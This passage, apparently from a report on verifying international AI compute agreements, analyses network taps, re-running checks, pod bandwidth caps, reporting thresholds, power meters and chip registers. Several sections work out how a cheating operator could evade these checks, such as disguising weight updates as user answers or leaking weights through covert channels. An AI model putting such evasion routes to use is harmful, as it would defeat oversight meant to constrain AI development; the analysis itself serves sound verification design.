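4. The prover keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The prover supplies the matching data to an isolated facility inside its own data centre.
6. Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, check that the data match the hashes. They then run the declared computation again and compare the result with the recorded one.
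7. The computers check whether the work complied with the rules. If they agree, only their verdict leaves the facility.

The tap attached the timestamps in the April note, but in the June version the two parties record the time themselves, which removes one way for a compromised tap to leak information.

A prover fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a hash. A different result on re-running is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the prover's records. When the computers disagree, they release no verdict and the parties investigate. Cankaya left open what an investigation would involve and warned that too many false alarms could destroy an agreement.

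Re-running a model can give slightly different outputs, because computers round the results of fractional arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. To allow an exact re-run, the prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model, the software version and the batch size. With these details, other hardware can emulate the original rounding.

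Random checks keep the work small. If a fraction p of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Regardless of the total number of records, 300 checks give a verifier a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1% of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance if the operator falsified 0.1%.

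Re-running training takes more compute than re-running a single answer. An Ironwood pod is about 131 times as fast as a GB200 rack, so a verification facility with one such rack would need about five and a half days to repeat one hour of the pod's training. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's takes the pod 52 days, or 1,248 hours. Repeating 12 of those hours would take the rack more than two months (own arithmetic).

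The rack could repeat one training step in about ten minutes, but it would need the model's exact state just before that step. The prover normally saves that state only at checkpoints. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computation each check needs but add storage traffic. A verifier could instead demand a larger facility, which would be harder to secure.

### What a run inside one pod would still show

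In the working paper, Cankaya suggested that for serving models, a monitored unit could be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators. For training, the unit would have to be larger, possibly the whole cluster, unless taps also covered the storage and compute links. A TPU pod that runs an entire training job can be treated as one monitored unit. Gradients stay inside the pod, but data still has to enter and results still have to leave.

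Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which take up 62 terabytes at four bytes each. An Ironwood pod would need 52 days for the same training run, so it would read the tokens at an average of only about 14 megabytes per second.

Checkpoints are much larger than the text the chips read between them. To resume training, an operator needs the weights and the optimiser state, which take 12 bytes per parameter by Foreman's accounting, or about 4.9 terabytes per checkpoint. Saving one every hour would mean writing 1.35 gigabytes per second on average, roughly a hundred times the rate of the training text. Over the whole run, the checkpoints would total about 6 petabytes.

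Hourly checkpoints are realistic. Konishi and colleagues planned their storage for jobs that train a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs and save several terabytes every hour. By Foreman's accounting, a checkpoint for that model would take up less than one terabyte, so the estimate for Llama 3.1 may be too low.

| Trace | Tap that could record it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training text arriving at the site | edge | 62 TB |
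| Training text going into the pod | storage | 62 TB, averaging 14 MB/s |
| Checkpoint | storage | about 4.9 TB each |
| Finished weights leaving the site | edge | 810 GB |
| Gradients | none outside the pod | – |

A storage tap can provide a rough estimate of training compute. A checkpoint's size indicates the number of parameters, and the amount of data the pod reads indicates the number of tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's published total. A verifier enforcing a compute cap could therefore make this estimate without observing gradients (own analysis).

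But the estimate would often be too low. If the pod reads the text once and reuses it, the tap counts the tokens only once. Reinforcement learning is even harder to measure, because the model generates much of its own training data inside the pod. For a model with many experts, the estimate could be far too high, because each token uses only a few of them.

The volume of traffic alone would not reveal such a run. SAKURAONE's storage can handle about 100 gigabytes per second for its 800 GPUs, and reading the Llama text would use less than 0.02% of that. A terabyte-sized file could also be either a dataset or a model that the operator is loading for customers. So the verifier has to find out what the data are by choosing hashes and comparing the matching data with the prover's declarations.

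If an undeclared run accounted for one in 200 storage records, 600 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes the checks can detect a false explanation, and the data and checkpoints pass through a tapped storage link. Inspectors would have to confirm that the pod has no other storage large enough for the run.

### Whether edge and storage taps are enough

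Cankaya argued that taps at the edge and on storage links provide most of the assurance even when a job stays entirely on a rack's copper links. The verifier can't measure the training directly in that case but can still check what went in and came out.

This argument is stronger for training than for some other violations. Cankaya noted that storage taps can help detect when an undeclared model is loaded, but not additional, secret use of a declared one. A training run produces new weights, which the operator will normally want to save many times, whereas someone who misuses an approved model does not need to save anything comparable.

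But that assurance depends on the capacity of covert channels, which Cankaya considered the most important unknown. Cankaya guessed that countermeasures could reduce it to about 100 bits per second, but stressed that the underlying numbers were informed guesses at best. At that rate, copying a 405-billion-parameter model (810 gigabytes) out of the site would take about 2,000 years.

Cankaya and colleagues' worst case was much more worrying. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs used entirely to serve customers, they estimated that the largest remaining channel could carry about 40 megabits per second, enough to leak the same model in less than two days. They expected that exactly re-running the models' outputs could bring this channel close to zero, but called it the main remaining problem until someone solves it.

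The two figures rest on different assumptions, so they do not form a proper range of uncertainty, but they differ by a factor of 400,000. Under the lower figure, a secretly trained model could not be moved out of its data centre, while under the higher one, edge taps would only delay the transfer and the verifier would have to rely on detecting the training itself.

Even the lower figure leaves a gap, because an operator could use the model without moving it. Cankaya and colleagues identified secret computation with a very small output as the remaining risk, and recommended checking how much work the chips do as well as what they send. Their edge tap is designed to stop secret results from leaving, but it does not directly prevent the computation. Under a pause on large training runs, the training itself would break the rule, before the operator tried to send anything out.

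*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats network taps as one of six partly independent layers of verification. The others include security features in the chips, power sensors, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues liked that taps can be added to existing chips, but thought the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware near the chips. They also listed an unsolved problem, which is how to prove from the data exchanged between accelerators that a cluster ran only the declared job. They expected that operators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

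Cankaya's claim about edge and storage taps is therefore plausible for pretraining in one pod, if the site is physically secure and all storage traffic crosses a tap. Pretraining needs a large dataset and produces large files over several weeks, which gives the verifier many records to check. The claim is weaker for reinforcement learning, which may bring in little outside data, and for work whose useful results are small.

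### Tests since April 2026

Most work since the April note has been on designs and components. Cankaya and colleagues first published their edge-tap design on 28 April 2026. They wrote that the setup still needed empirical validation and estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The smallest useful demonstration would need one server running a model, one tap and one verification server.

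Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of the design in Python, and the simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at a data centre's edge is about 2,600 times as fast. They pointed out that other researchers had already built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Those researchers assumed that a single trusted party would control the devices, whereas a treaty would need a device that two rivals can accept.

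Cankaya reported in the working paper of 23 June that the engineering company Amodo Design had compared tap technologies, focusing on light budgets, reliability and delay. Amodo was still investigating whether passive splitters work at modern link speeds under realistic conditions. If they do not, taps on storage and compute links will take longer to deploy and cost more, and verifiers may have to concentrate on the edge.

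According to the same paper, no one had yet built the traffic-cleaning part of an active tap in fixed FPGA circuits. Re-running had advanced further. Cankaya had emulated a chip's rounding well enough to reproduce the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model, but the software was a proof of concept not built for speed, and the model was about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Supply may also limit how soon taps could cover the world's data centres. The note estimates that existing AI chips equal about 15 million H100s, or 58,600 scalable units. Its parts list includes 390,600 optical switches, the number needed for the 100 million H100s it projects for 2027. At one switch per unit, existing chips would need about 58,600 (own arithmetic). Manufacturers produced around 10,000 switches in 2023, and an industry forecast puts production above 50,000 by 2029. Cankaya therefore suggested starting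 with edge taps, adding storage taps over several months or a year, and building up taps on compute links over several years.

### What taps between pods can still prove

Taps between pods remain useful against runs too large for one pod. The table shows the largest run that could stay on one side of the taps for 90 days, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation).

| Taps between | Chips in each unit | Largest run without crossing a tap, FLOP |
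|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks | 72 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Scalable units of H100s | 256 | 7.9 × 10²³ |
| Scalable units of eight GB200 racks | 576 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Ironwood pods | 9,216 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

Suppose an operator declares that each of its Ironwood pods runs independently. For 90 days, a verifier samples traffic on every link between the pods and finds only traffic that matches declared work. This would be good evidence that the operator did not join the pods for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16, which is too much for one pod in that time. But it would not show whether the operator carried out a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which any one of the pods could have finished by itself.

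The limit rises with time and with faster number formats. Over nine months, one pod could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP alone, so clean samples from the links would no longer rule out a run of that size. A verifier who relies on these taps needs to know both how many chips a pod has and how long it has been doing the same job.

Random sampling could still work when training uses methods that reduce communication. In the earlier example of two pods training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a random 0.01% sample would capture about 36 gigabytes from each pod, even with Covenant-72B's compression. That would give the verifier plenty of data to compare with the declarations, but no published test has shown how reliably it could identify compressed updates.

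In an Nvidia cluster, the same equipment could expose much smaller training runs. Taps between scalable units of 256 H100s could reveal a run about 84 times smaller than taps between Ironwood pods could, because each unit has far less computing power than a pod.

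## Design studies: keeping pods small and limiting their outside links

Taps between Ironwood pods can miss a large training run because a single pod has enough computing power for one. Some researchers instead propose that operators divide their chips into small groups, with fast links inside each group and restricted links out of it. Training a large model across many groups would then take impractically long, and a verifier could guard the boundaries without reading the traffic. The researchers call these groups pods, whether or not they match a scale-up domain.

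### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

In a 2024 RAND report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", in which manufacturers would build chips that communicate at high speed only with a small preset group of other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. A root of trust, a secure component used to verify the rest of the hardware, would protect the list of permitted chips. The chips would also check for altered firmware or added chips and stop working if they found any.

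O'Gara and colleagues also described an "adjustable cap". Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. It will not connect to more than a set number of chips, and only a regulator or another trusted body can change that number. An operator with permission for a larger job could get a higher cap without buying new chips.

Encryption could enforce either rule. If chips encrypted everything they sent, a regulator could control which chips received the keys to read it. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits to encrypt traffic on PCIe, the connection to the server's ordinary processors, but its NVLink ports and the links between Google's TPUs would probably need similar circuits.

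Large clusters replace failed parts all the time, so a fixed set of chips needs a secure way to admit replacements, but a cheating operator might use the same procedure to enlarge the set. O'Gara and colleagues left this as an open question. They also pointed out that an operator might not have to tamper with every chip. In data-parallel training, a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between otherwise compliant pods.

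In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that limits built into chips would take three to five years, because operators would need new hardware. They preferred limits in the networking equipment, which they thought would take less than two years and work with existing chips. But this approach requires inspectors to have access to the data centre, and operators could quickly remove the limits if their government abandoned the agreement.

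### Why serving a model needs so little bandwidth

When a company serves a model to customers, text tokens enter and leave the pod, but copies of the model in different pods exchange nothing. Training across pods requires them to exchange gradients or activations, which are far larger than the text. A cap on outside bandwidth can therefore slow training while leaving room for serving.

Scher and Thiergart illustrated the difference with Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. They chose that size because Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs for most of pretraining. Such a pod contains 16 scale-up domains of eight GPUs each.

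| Traffic for one pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Tokens, when serving the model | at most 85 kilobytes per second |
| Gradients, exchanged at every step | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Gradients, 100 times smaller and 100 times less often | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Suggested cap | 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit) |

The gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the tokens. Even with low-communication methods such as DiLoCo combined with compression (third row), the cap would make training about 100 times slower. Scher and Thiergart presented these numbers as an illustration, not a recommendation. They extrapolated the serving rate from a test on 16 GPUs, which they called a major source of error.

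The difference is smaller if the operator splits the model's layers between pods. A Llama token takes 17 bits, while its activations are 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, about 15,000 times as much (own arithmetic). Scher and Thiergart considered a model that represents each token with only 5,000 numbers and spreads its layers over 128 pods. Under the cap, the pods could train on 12.5 tokens per second. Cutting the traffic a hundredfold would raise that to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

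Measurements from a working cluster support the training half of this comparison. On SAKURAONE, Konishi and colleagues recorded 22.9 gigabytes per second on the upward links of one group of servers at the peak of a large job. That is over 180 times a cap of 1 gigabit per second and about 180,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap. But the job also used a second group of servers, for which they had no data, and the counters included traffic from any other jobs. The readings were also one-minute averages, which hide short bursts.

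Under the low cap, honest operators would need about 75 days to load Llama into a pod. Scher and Thiergart suggested a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. A pod could then load the model in about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second.

A cheating operator could use the same window to exchange gradients. But at the pace of Meta's run, the pods would take about 28,000 steps between windows (own arithmetic), and in the DiLoCo experiments an interval of only 1,000 steps made the model slightly worse. So the windows are probably a minor loophole for pretraining, although a verifier would still want to know what crossed the link during them.

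### Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a brief from August 2026, describes a design with a looser cap but two additional obstacles. The company intends the design to deter operators from training models larger than those an agreement allows them to serve. Its example pod is one GB200 rack, which is a single scale-up domain of 72 GPUs.

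Lucid Computing sized the pod to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable. At one byte each, the parameters take up 6 of the pod's 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, leaving the rest for users' conversations. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take 480 terabytes at 8 bytes per parameter, or 36 racks for a single copy. At 16 bytes, the figure Foreman used, it would take 960 terabytes, or 72 racks. Memory is therefore the first obstacle to training such a model with DiLoCo, which requires each group of chips to hold a whole copy.

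The second obstacle is a cap on the bandwidth of each rack's outside links, which Lucid Computing set at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing estimated that a rack can read at most 450,000 tokens of users' text per second. At four bytes each, this is 1.8 megabytes per second, or 5 to 6 with formatting and encryption. Images need far more bandwidth per token, so a rack processing mostly images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second. The cap is twice what the busiest honest rack would need.

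The third obstacle is a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods may not contact one another directly. If an operator splits a model into 16 stages, one per pod, only one pod in 16 can use a given stage's output. Most messages therefore reach pods that cannot use them and take up those pods' limited bandwidth.

### Where the factor of 350 comes from

Lucid Computing combined the three obstacles in one formula:

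slowdown = v × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × c).

Here v is the number of tokens per second that one pod could train on without restrictions, and S is the number of stages. Each token crosses S − 1 boundaries going forward and S − 1 going back, with b bytes sent at each crossing. f is the share of pods that can use a message, and c is the cap.

For the model with 60 trillion parameters, v is 12,000 tokens per second and c is 125 megabytes per second. If the operator also uses the memory of the rack's ordinary processors, each rack has 30.5 terabytes, so S is 16 and f is 1/16. Activations take about 32 kilobytes per token. With these values, training is about 1,500 times slower, or 370 times if the operator can compress the activations fourfold without harming the model. Lucid Computing's main estimate is a slowdown of at least 350 times.

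The brief applies this to a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Without restrictions, 440 racks would finish it in three months. With a 370-fold slowdown, 10,000 racks (720,000 GPUs) would need about four years. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the slowed run would cost $50–100 billion.

Nobody has yet built or tested the design. Lucid Computing, which is developing it and plans to test a prototype on a partner's cluster, has an interest in favourable estimates. It used an AI research tool, which it described as a "Claude/Fable Deep Research analysis", to produce the appendix that contains these calculations. The formula and arithmetic are easy to check, but the inputs need more scrutiny.

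The training speed in the brief appears too high. It implies that a rack peaks at 0.72 exaFLOP/s in FP8, but doubling the FP16 speed in the earlier comparison of pods gives only about 0.32. Chip makers sometimes publish a higher speed for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, which may explain the difference. With the lower speed, the slowdown falls from a factor of 370 to about 170, because slower chips lose less by waiting for the network. The restricted run would still take about as long, because the links limit its speed.

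The operator's control over which pods sit behind each router matters more. Lucid Computing warned that an operator with this control might put 100 pods with the same stage behind one router, so that any pod the router picked would be the right one. The slowdown would then drop to between 90 and 220 times, or about 25 times with compressed activations. To prevent this, an auditor would have to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, a cheating operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move the stages back into place through the capped links.

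The factor of 350 also applies only to a model ten times the size of the one the pods serve. The next table applies the formula to smaller models (own calculation), assuming that the share of parameters used per token and the width of activations stay the same, and that the operator can compress activations fourfold.

| Parameters | Training state | Racks for one copy | Slowdown at the brief's chip speed | Slowdown at the lower speed |
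|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 48 TB | 2 | about 30× | about 14× |
| 12 trillion | 96 TB | 4 | about 95× | about 40× |
| 60 trillion | 480 TB | 16 | about 375× | about 170× |

A 14-fold slowdown would still deter a company, but a government with many racks and several years might accept it. The design would therefore be much better at stopping a tenfold jump in model size than at stopping a rival from training its own copy of today's best model.

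### Models small enough for one rack

A GB200 rack has enough GPU memory to hold the whole training state of a smaller model, up to about 1.7 trillion parameters at 8 bytes per parameter. Lucid Computing excluded training inside a single pod from its estimates and left it to a later phase, in which verifiers would re-run samples of the work. But the company claimed that the router and cap would prevent such runs from using several pods efficiently.

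That claim is doubtful for DiLoCo. Every pod needs the same averaged update, so random routing does little harm because the update is useful to whichever pod receives it. Each pod can send out its weight changes disguised as answers to users, and an outside program can average them.

Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in 90 days would take 76 racks at full efficiency. If the racks share a batch of 16 million tokens, each step takes about 8 seconds. If they exchange 4-bit differences every 500 steps, each rack has to send and receive 203 gigabytes every 66 minutes, or 0.41 gigabits per second (own arithmetic). This is less than half of Lucid Computing's cap.

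The model might turn out worse than one trained normally. The DiLoCo experiments used much smaller models and far fewer groups, so their results may not hold at this scale. Still, any obstacle would come from the training method, not the cap.

A verifier could tighten the cap by setting separate limits for inbound and outbound traffic, as Scher and Thiergart suggested. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack serving text sends out only 1 to 2 megabytes per second. Under an outbound cap of 2 megabytes per second, the rack would need 28 hours to send its 203-gigabyte update. Covenant-72B's stronger compression would shrink the update to about 11 gigabytes, which the rack could send in an hour and a half. Nobody has shown that this compression works with such long intervals between exchanges, but a cap set just above what serving needs leaves little safety margin if compression improves.

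### Dividing a TPU pod

Lucid Computing's first obstacle depends on how much memory a pod has. The table shows how many units of each type an operator would need to hold one copy of the 60-trillion-parameter model during training, counting only the accelerators' own memory (own arithmetic).

| Unit | Memory | Units needed at 8 bytes per parameter | At 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood cube, 64 chips | 12.3 TB | 40 | 79 |
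| GB200 NVL72 | 13.5 TB | 36 | 72 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 49 TB | 10 | 20 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (planned) | 144 TB | 4 | 7 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (planned) | 576 TB | 1 | 2 |
| TPU v5p pod | 851 TB | 1 | 2 |
| Ironwood pod | 1,769 TB | 1 | 1 |

An Ironwood pod has almost four times the memory the model needs at 8 bytes per parameter. All the traffic between its stages could stay on the pod's fast links, so neither the cap nor the random router would slow that traffic down.

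One pod would take about 680 days to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8. Eight pods could finish it in about 85 days if each held a full copy of the model and they exchanged updates as in DiLoCo. Each update would be 30 terabytes in 4-bit numbers. If each pod processed 4 million tokens per step and exchanged updates every 500 steps, it would need about 85 gigabits per second of bandwidth (own arithmetic).

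Whether the cap allows the eight-pod run depends on whether the verifier sets it per chip or per pod. Lucid Computing's cap is about 14 megabits per second for each GPU. At the same rate per chip, an Ironwood pod would get 128 gigabits per second, which is enough for the run. If the whole pod got only 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take almost three days instead of 47 minutes. But the pod would then have to share the outside bandwidth of one GB200 rack among 128 times as many chips, which is far too little to serve images at full speed.

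The better solution is to divide the pod. A cube of 64 Ironwood chips has slightly less memory than a GB200 rack, so it can hold a 6-trillion-parameter model for serving but only a fortieth of the training state of a 60-trillion-parameter model. If operators ran each cube as a separate pod, Lucid Computing's calculation would apply to Google's hardware almost unchanged.

The verifier would have to control two networks. The 64 chips in a cube can send and receive a total of 6.4 terabits per second over the data-centre network, so the operator would have to throttle that connection to about 1/6,400 of its capacity. The optical links between cubes would all have to be off, because even a few could carry activations much faster than the cap allows.

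Google's optical circuit switches make the second task harder because they let the operator reconnect cubes without moving a cable. A security camera can show that nobody has touched the fibres, but not where the switches' mirrors are pointing. The verifier would need a trustworthy record of every switch setting, or a controller that the operator cannot override.

Unplugging the fibres would make inspection simpler. Spare cubes would no longer matter much, since a broken chip would affect only the model running in its own cube. But the operator would have to bring the inspectors back before rejoining cubes for a permitted job.

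### What operators would give up

Lucid Computing would restrict every pod to accepting requests and returning answers. If a model needs to search the web or run code, it has to write the instruction into its answer. A program outside the pod carries it out and sends the result back as a new request. The company expected this to require only modest changes to ordinary chat services, but to considerably disrupt the work of developers who debug models interactively, fine-tune them or give them direct access to stored data.

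Random routing also increases the computation needed for long conversations. A pod normally keeps its results from processing the earlier part of a conversation, so it only has to process the new text. If the next request goes to a random pod, that pod has to process the whole conversation again. Suppose an AI agent makes 50 requests, the first containing 10,000 tokens and each later one 2,000 more than the last. A single pod that kept its results would process 108,000 tokens in total, while randomly chosen pods would process 2.95 million, about 27 times as many (own example). Lucid Computing's bandwidth estimate accounts for the repeated text, but the brief leaves the effect on speed to further research.

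Changing models also takes longer. Loading 6 terabytes of weights at 1 gigabit per second takes over 13 hours. Under Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap, a developer might have to stop generating images and video in most pods, or accept closer monitoring of the pods that generate them.

The design also needs physical security around each pod, not just around the whole site. Scher and Thiergart suggested enclosing pods in Faraday cages, metal shields that block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could be enough for distributed training. Lucid Computing called for cameras, special enclosures, random inspections and an initial check inside every GPU machine.

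In return, operators wouldn't have to give the verifier access to the weights or users' data, or make their computations exactly repeatable. Lucid Computing argued that this would make its design quicker to deploy than network taps with re-running, although it accepted that re-running offers stronger guarantees. Quicker deployment would be a good reason to consider the design for an agreement that has to take effect soon, but operators would still need separate, unrestricted machines for any training the agreement allows.

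### Larger pods for serving models

Chip makers are moving towards larger pods, partly because they make serving cheaper. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that about ten chips could hold some of the best models, but that pods of perhaps 128 chips would serve them more efficiently. Lucid Computing estimates that a GB200 rack reads about 6 terabytes of weights each time it generates the next token for its users. If the operator spreads those weights over more chips, each chip reads less and the answers come sooner.

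Nvidia's scale-up domains have grown from eight H100s to 72 GB200s, and the company plans domains of 576 and later 1,152 GPUs. Larger pods do not weaken the design if the permitted models grow as fast, because the next tenfold jump would need more memory too. But if an agreement froze model size, operators who replaced their hardware would get more memory per pod, while a forbidden model's training state would stay the same size.

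A verifier could require operators to divide the new machines, as with TPU pods, but the pieces may still be large. If an operator split an NVL576 into its eight racks, each rack would have 72 terabytes of memory, and seven racks could hold the training state that takes 36 racks of GB200s.

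## Registers, site observation and inspection: monitoring that does not rely on pod boundaries

Monitors use chip registers, satellite images and inspections to try to find chips, count them and estimate how much training they could do. These methods do not depend on detecting traffic between pods. But a training run in one pod can still go unreported if a rule's reporting threshold is too high.

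### Reporting thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the US Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters and stayed in force until January 2025. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) and could in theory perform 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI" (Federal Register, 2023). Owners had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

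One Ironwood pod has less than half that speed, even in FP8. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold was open to interpretation. An owner who counted in FP8 could have put two Ironwood pods in one data centre without reporting them, and one who counted in BF16 could have put in four. Running in FP8 at 40% utilisation, two pods can do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

The order also required developers to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, whatever hardware they used. A developer who trained such a model in one Ironwood pod would have had to report the model but not the pod.

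For foreign customers of American cloud companies, however, the order required a model to meet both tests. It called for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. A customer who rented one Ironwood pod could have passed 10²⁶ operations in 68 days in FP8, but the model would not have met this definition because one pod is below the cluster threshold.

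*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far lower threshold. Under its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, operators could keep a cluster outside monitored facilities only if it had no more computing power than 16 H100s and no more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The table compares both thresholds with actual hardware (own arithmetic, assuming that FP8 doubles the 16-bit speed).

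| Hardware | Share of the US threshold, 16-bit | Share of the US threshold, FP8 | H100-equivalents (treaty limit: 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood cube, 64 chips | 0.15% | 0.3% | 150 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 0.16% | 0.3% | 164 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 | 16% | 32% | 16,384 |
| Ironwood pod | 21% | 43% | 21,500 |

Seven Ironwood chips would exceed the treaty's limits on both speed and memory. Scher and colleagues list a GB200 rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as examples of clusters the treaty would cover. Three ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building would also be covered, so the treaty would apply to many more owners than the US order did.

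The treaty's unit of computing power mostly avoids the problem of number formats. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same rating at either length. For the total compute of a training run, Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

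The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilisation in BF16, an Ironwood pod would reach the higher threshold in about 33 hours. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unmonitored, would take five years. But it could pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so some runs that require approval could take place on unmonitored machines.

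An operator might also combine many clusters that are each below the limit. According to a simulation in Robi Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, splitting training among small sites makes it more expensive but still possible.

### Satellite images and power data

Rahman wrote that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and land to hide, and that monitors can track them through satellite images and the power grid. The images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, which an analyst can use to estimate how much power a site can draw and roughly how many chips it can hold. Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to estimate the size of the Arizona cluster behind GPT-4.5.

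Google puts the power of a full Ironwood pod at nearly 10 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 MW. A pod would use only about 1% of that, and a change in customer demand or the weather could alter the site's power use by as much. An outside observer could tell that the site was large and busy, but not which of its chips were training a model.

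A pod on a separate site would also be hard to identify, because many ordinary data centres use 10 MW or more. A monitor could not tell from the building or its electricity bill that the site was training AI, and would need other evidence, such as chip delivery records.

Monitors can still use power data to estimate an upper limit on a site's training compute. A site that can supply only 10 MW can run about one Ironwood pod, which can perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16 over 90 days. The limit rises as chips become more efficient, so monitors would have to keep updating it.

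The same method can give the power use of a cluster at each reporting threshold. A cluster of Ironwood chips at the US threshold in FP8 would draw about 24 MW, and monitors could plausibly find it from outside. Seven chips are enough to exceed the treaty's limit, and they draw less than 8 kW, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. No satellite could find a cluster that small, so the treaty has to rely on tracking the chips.

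Meters inside a site can give more detail. Baker and colleagues described a system in which the operator declares every large job, and a verifier checks whether those jobs account for all the computing that the power readings imply. If a pod used enough electricity for 90 days of full work but the declared jobs account for only 60 days, the operator has to explain the rest.

Each pod needs its own meter, because the smallest run this method can expose depends on both the estimate's accuracy and how much hardware each meter covers. If the estimate can be off by 5%, an operator running one Ironwood pod for 90 days in BF16 could hide about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as DeepSeek-V3's whole training run. With one meter for a site of 90 such pods, the hidden amount could reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the estimated training compute of Claude Opus 4 (own arithmetic).

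Power meters are ordinary equipment, but the methods for analysing their readings are not ready. According to Baker and colleagues, estimating a given AI job's power signature and the best utilisation it could achieve is an open research problem. An operator could exploit this uncertainty by claiming that a declared job had run inefficiently.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and earlier research to work out how states could check compliance with rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. They divided the problem into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that those models comply with the rules. It also has to account for all the computing at known data centres, to detect secret runs in declared pods, and confirm that there are no hidden data centres, to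 rule out secret pods.

Baker and colleagues' six layers are security features in chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four tasks, so that if one has a weakness, the verifier can still rely on the others. Satellite images are only a supplement, because the group considered them less robust.

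Monitors must also find undeclared clusters. Cankaya and colleagues exclude the prevention of undeclared computing from the scope of their edge taps, since a tap can only monitor a cluster that somebody has found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that monitoring declared chips is only as effective as its coverage of the world's total stock.

A register's coverage would have to be very high to rule out a single pod. Cankaya's April note on taps uses a figure of about 15 million H100-equivalents for the world's AI chips. A register that missed 1% of them would leave out the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, or seven Ironwood pods (own arithmetic).

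The next table shows how far the main methods have developed and how much they depend on pod size.

| Method | State of development in late 2026 | Dependence on pod size |
|---|---|---|
| Central register of chips | proposed | none |
| Location checks | prototype; commercial version in development | none |
| Sampling chips for training records | proposed | none directly; depends on chips per run |
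| Counting each chip's compute | proposed | low, if the counters show which chips worked together |
| Power accounting | meters exist, analysis does not | high if one meter covers many pods |
| Inspections | in use for export controls | low |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | usable now | none directly |

### Chip registers and location checks

Export controls offer the closest existing model for a chip register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, keep a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. For now, BIS has export filings and licence applications, which show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many are in its data centre today. Some foreign data centres with a special authorisation already have to keep inventory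 logs and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald suggested testing such a register by asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a US embassy or similar office, too little time to retrieve it secretly from another country. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips and smuggled 9,216 of them abroad, enough for an Ironwood pod. Requests for 31 random chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (own arithmetic).

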